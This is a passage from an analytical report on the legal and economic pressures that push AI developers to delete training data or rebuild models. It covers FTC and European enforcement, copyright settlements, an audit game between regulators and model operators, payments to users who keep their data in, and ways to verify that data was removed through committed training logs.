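All of these were specialised systems that cost far less to replace than a large language model. No public order appears to have forced a company to delete a foundation model.

The most recent American deletion also involved face-recognition models. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave the AI company Clarifai about 3 million users' photos, violating its own privacy policy. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026, and Clarifai then deleted the photos and the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing.

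OkCupid paid nothing in its settlement with the FTC. The settlement bars the company and its affiliate from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). The trade publication Global Dating Insights explains that the FTC has no authority to fine companies for this type of violation. WW did pay $1.5 million, because a separate law on children's privacy allows penalties.

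Where no fine is possible, the main threat is the deletion order itself, and that gives a developer surprisingly little reason to rebuild early. If it waits, it has to rebuild only if the order comes. Let q be the chance of an order and S the extra sales it would lose by having to act under a deadline. Rebuilding early then pays only if

S > C × (1 − q) ÷ q

If a rebuild costs $190 million and the chance of an order is 5%, S would have to exceed $3.6 billion. Everalbum's 90-day deadline would leave a frontier developer 32 days for post-training and safety tests after a 58-day training run. That schedule is tight, but meeting it might avoid most of the lost sales.

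Whether deletion is a fair remedy depends on how much the data contributed to the model. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* argues that a company allowed to keep a model built on improperly obtained photos keeps the gains from its misconduct. This argument is persuasive for Everalbum, which developed its models with its users' photos, but weaker when the disputed data is a billionth of a model's training corpus. *Forget Me Not?*, by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, reports the legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend's view that courts should consider the company's culpability, the data's contribution and any milder alternatives. The paper suggests that regulators match the remedy to the harm, using filters or selective edits for narrow problems and deletion for serious ones.

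The FTC seems less inclined to order deletion than it used to be. According to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*, Commissioner Mark Meador said on the day of the OkCupid settlement that such remedies "are viewed as the more extreme measures", although he ruled nothing out. The agency has also cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. That order did not concern model deletion, but Hogan Lovells interprets the cancellation as a sign of lighter AI enforcement in general in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how other enforcers and private litigants have begun to ask for model destruction, so the risk may be shifting from the FTC to the courts.

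### European regulators

European authorities have had the power to order erasure for years, but they have mostly used it on stored data. Several ordered Clearview AI, which built a face-search engine from photos on the web, to delete residents' data. In March 2023, Italy's regulator stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data, then let ChatGPT return a month later after OpenAI added privacy notices and ways to object. The regulator did not make OpenAI delete a model. In August 2024, under pressure from the Irish regulator, X agreed to stop training its Grok model on posts it had collected from European users over the previous three months.

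Recent interventions have also focused on keeping data out of future training. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* reports that large technology companies promised not to train on private communications in Europe, after talks described in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026).

In Britain, ten developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, changed their data protection practices or promised to do so after scrutiny by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In a statement quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*, the ICO acknowledges that current training practices "present technical challenges" for complying with the law, and it has raised the problem with the government. Heaton (2026) reports in *The ICO is asking how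 businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the ICO also accepts that removing a person's details from a trained model is an unsolved problem. The ICO is therefore unlikely to impose the maximum fine on a developer for failing to remove them.

### The *New York Times* and Anthropic's settlement

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT and other language models that incorporate its articles, along with the training sets. The case was still pending in November 2026.

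Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors is several times the cost of rebuilding a model, but it did not require Anthropic to rebuild any. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers past conduct and does not resolve claims about what Anthropic's models output.

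The penalty P in the inequality should therefore include only the amount that a rebuild would avoid. Anthropic could have retrained every model it had and still owed the authors for downloading the books. Even a very large penalty for acquiring data unlawfully gives a developer no reason to remove that data's influence from its weights, though it does give other developers a strong reason to buy their books.

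### The audit game

The chance of a penalty also depends on how hard regulators look. Lin and colleagues model this as a game between an operator, meaning the company that runs the model, and an auditor. The operator receives deletion requests and picks ε, which measures how far its edited model may differ from a retrained one. At ε = 0 it removes the data perfectly, and at ε = ∞ it ignores the requests. Its utility from the edited model is

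u(ε) = −Gη²/ε

where η is the share of the training data that people have withdrawn and G is a constant that depends on the model. The result is negative because it represents lost accuracy. Halving ε doubles the loss, and doubling the withdrawn share quadruples it.

The auditor picks the number of tests, m. If false alarms are ignored, the chance of catching the operator is

1 − e^(−mε)

so careless removal is easier to detect. An operator that fails any test pays a fine and has to redo the removal to a required standard ε₀. The auditor wants low ε and income from fines, but has to pay for each test.

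The table gives the game's solution when neither side sees the other's choice. It uses a fine of 20, a cost of 1 per test, G = 2,000 and ε₀ = 0.1, all taken from the paper's simulations.

| Share of data withdrawn | Operator's ε | Auditor's tests | Chance of a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 4.5% | 0.13 | 7.4 | 63% |
| 25% | 0.18 | 7.1 | 72% |

As requests rise, thorough removal reduces accuracy more, so the operator removes data less thoroughly. Once requests exceed about 4.5%, the removal is poor enough that the auditor can run fewer tests and still catch the operator more often. Lin and colleagues call this a paradox, although the number of tests here falls only from 7.4 to 7.1. With a fine of 30, it falls from 11.0 to 9.8. They see a real-world parallel in China, which introduced less frequent audits in 2025 despite steep fines and an expected increase in requests.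 But the Chinese rules cover the handling of personal information in general, and China may just have wanted to reduce the burden on businesses.

The auditor does better by announcing the number of tests in advance than by keeping it secret, because it can then choose the number to influence how thoroughly the operator removes the data. In the simulations, announcing raised the auditor's payoff by up to 563% and the operator's by up to 41%. However, the auditor's payoff includes income from fines. If the auditor values that income highly enough, it announces fewer tests and the operator removes the data less thoroughly, which benefits both of them but harms the people who asked for deletion.

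The game fits large language models badly. Lin and colleagues tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits with 7,850 parameters and 1,000 training images. Its utility formula assumes a bowl-shaped error curve, which language models don't have. The novel is about three billionths of the 42-trillion-token corpus, so η² is about 10⁻¹⁷. Even if G were a billion times larger than in the experiment, the formula would predict almost no loss from removing the book nearly perfectly. A real developer hesitates because of the computing cost, which the operator's payoff leaves out.

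The detection formula assumes that the auditor has the best possible test and that repeated tests are independent. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tests on the same model may share errors. The formula also has no level of compliance at which an operator is safe from a fine. In the table's first row, the operator removes the data more thoroughly than the standard requires and still has a 40% chance of a fine. A real regulator would need a test that compliant companies can expect to pass.

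In the game, each increase in the fine improves removal a little less than the one before. But a developer can't rebuild only part of an undivided model, so raising the fine may have no effect until the expected penalty exceeds the cost of the rebuild.

### Paying people to leave their data in

Han, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Ignorance*, study a company that pays users not to withdraw. Their example is a mobile network operator that trains language models on customers' data. A user who withdraws x units of data gains privacy worth

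λ ln(x + 1)

where λ is how much she cares. The company's costs are lost accuracy, which grows exponentially with the amount withdrawn, and the time needed to retrain on the remaining data. If nobody withdraws anything, it doesn't have to retrain.

The company gradually raises the price it offers per unit of data, and users decide how much to leave in. Suppose a user has nine units and λ = 10. She leaves nothing in until the price exceeds 1. She leaves six units in at 2.5 and all nine only at 10. The company never needs to know her λ. In 5,000 simulated runs, this method achieved at least 99% of the total benefit of a scheme based on full knowledge of every user's preferences.

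The simulation's pricing results are encouraging, but the last units are the most expensive, and the company avoids retraining only if it gets all of them. If 100,000 people ask a frontier developer to delete their data, it could pay each of them up to $1,900 without exceeding the cost of a $190 million rebuild. If one person refuses, the developer still has to rebuild after paying the others. A developer that never intended to rebuild would not offer anything like $1,900. Payments would also attract requests from people who would not otherwise have made them, and under the GDPR someone who accepts money in return for consent can still withdraw that consent later.

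Payment works better with publishers, because the developer can negotiate with one owner and write the result into a licence. However, an owner that knows how much a rebuild would cost can demand a large part of that amount.

### Proving that the data is gone

If the developer says it has rebuilt the model without the novel, the weights can't prove it, as Liu's example of the fitted line showed. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a training log may not prove it either, because the developer could forge one.

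In a toy model that consists of a single number, each training step moves the number toward the average of a small batch of data. A batch of 4 and 6 moves it exactly as far as a batch of 3 and 7, because both average 5. If someone withdraws the 4, the developer can write a false log listing 3 and 7, and the log will match the weights. In a large corpus, a developer may find substitutes whose effect is close enough to pass as ordinary variation between runs. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced a model, so an auditor has to check the procedure.

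Training logs can help an auditor check compliance if the developer commits to them early. Before training starts, the developer could give an outside party a digital fingerprint of the corpus, the code and the order of the training data. It would also save the weights at regular intervals during the run. After a withdrawal, an auditor could search the recorded corpus for the withdrawn work, then rerun randomly chosen stretches of training to check that they lead from one saved version to the next. Because the fingerprint predates the withdrawal, the developer would have had to plan any forgery before anyone withdrew data.

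Rerunning 1% of the training, or ten of 1,000 stretches, would cost about $1.9 million. If the developer secretly used withdrawn data in 100 of the stretches, the auditor would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. If the developer hid the novel in a single stretch, the chance would be 1%. The method is therefore much better at catching widespread use of withdrawn data than a single hidden book. It also requires reruns to match the original training closely, which Abdullah X's bit-for-bit replay achieved on a far smaller model.

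Logs cannot show that a developer has no second copy of a model. To confirm that a whole model was deleted, regulators rely on signed statements, such as the one Clarifai gave the FTC in April 2026. These statements are useful mainly because lying to a federal agency is a crime.

### Three withdrawals

Suppose a man asks a developer to delete ten years of his forum posts. If the chance of a fine is 1.3% and its likely size is $20 million, the expected penalty is $260,000. That justifies deleting the files, blocking the posts from future training, filtering his phone number and perhaps making a cheap edit to the model, but not a $190 million rebuild. The developer should choose exclusion and suppression unless many people withdraw together or a regulator wants to make an example of the developer.

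When a publisher's archive licence expires and its terms let the developer keep its models, the developer deletes the files and does nothing else. If the licence requires it to retire the models, the publisher can easily see that they are still on sale, so the developer might face an 80% chance of paying $60 million in damages, an expected cost of $48 million. The dispute would also endanger $12 million of future licensing business, bringing the total at stake to $60 million. That is too little to justify a full rebuild, so the developer should offer to pay for an extension until its next base model is ready.

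The developer could have changed this result before training. Achille and colleagues note that restarting from a saved version costs least when the developer trains last on the data most likely to be withdrawn. If the archive appeared only in the final 5% of the run, repeating that part would cost about $9.5 million, plus the cost of new post-training. Rebuilding would then make financial sense if the post-training cost less than about $50 million.

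Suppose a court orders a developer to stop offering a model that has memorized lyrics from a music company's catalogue. Ignoring the order would bring repeated fines, so the chance of a penalty is close to 100%, and exclusion alone is no longer an option. If the court's country provides 5% of the developer's $50 billion annual revenue, withdrawing the model there loses about $208 million in sales a month, more than the cost of a complete rebuild. The developer would lose about $400 million in sales during the 58-day training run. With the cost of the rebuild, the total is about $590 million, so the music company can demand nearly that much to settle.

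A developer in this position should settle, unless it already has a clean model almost ready, as Suno did when it retired its old models six weeks after losing in Munich. The time a court allows for compliance matters a great deal. With a six-month grace period, which the Munich court refused OpenAI, the developer in this example could have rebuilt for $190 million without interrupting its service.

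### What developers' policies promise

Published policies match the prediction for individuals. OpenAI has a form where people can ask it to remove personal information from ChatGPT's answers, which is output suppression. When Anthropic began training on consumer conversations in 2025, it told users that turning off the training setting would keep their stored chats out of future training runs, but that runs already under way and finished models would still include them.

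Developers have defended the same position to regulators. The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* summarises responses to a consultation in which developers mostly argued that retraining to erase someone's data was impractical or technically infeasible. They preferred output filters. Civil society groups replied that a developer unable to honor people's rights is acting unlawfully and must retrain.

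This agreement supports the inequality only modestly, because developers who had never calculated the chance of a fine would probably write the same policies if they found retraining too expensive. Publishers' archives would be a better test because the stakes vary more between contracts, but the terms are mostly confidential. There is little evidence on injunctions besides Suno, which had commercial reasons to replace its models anyway.
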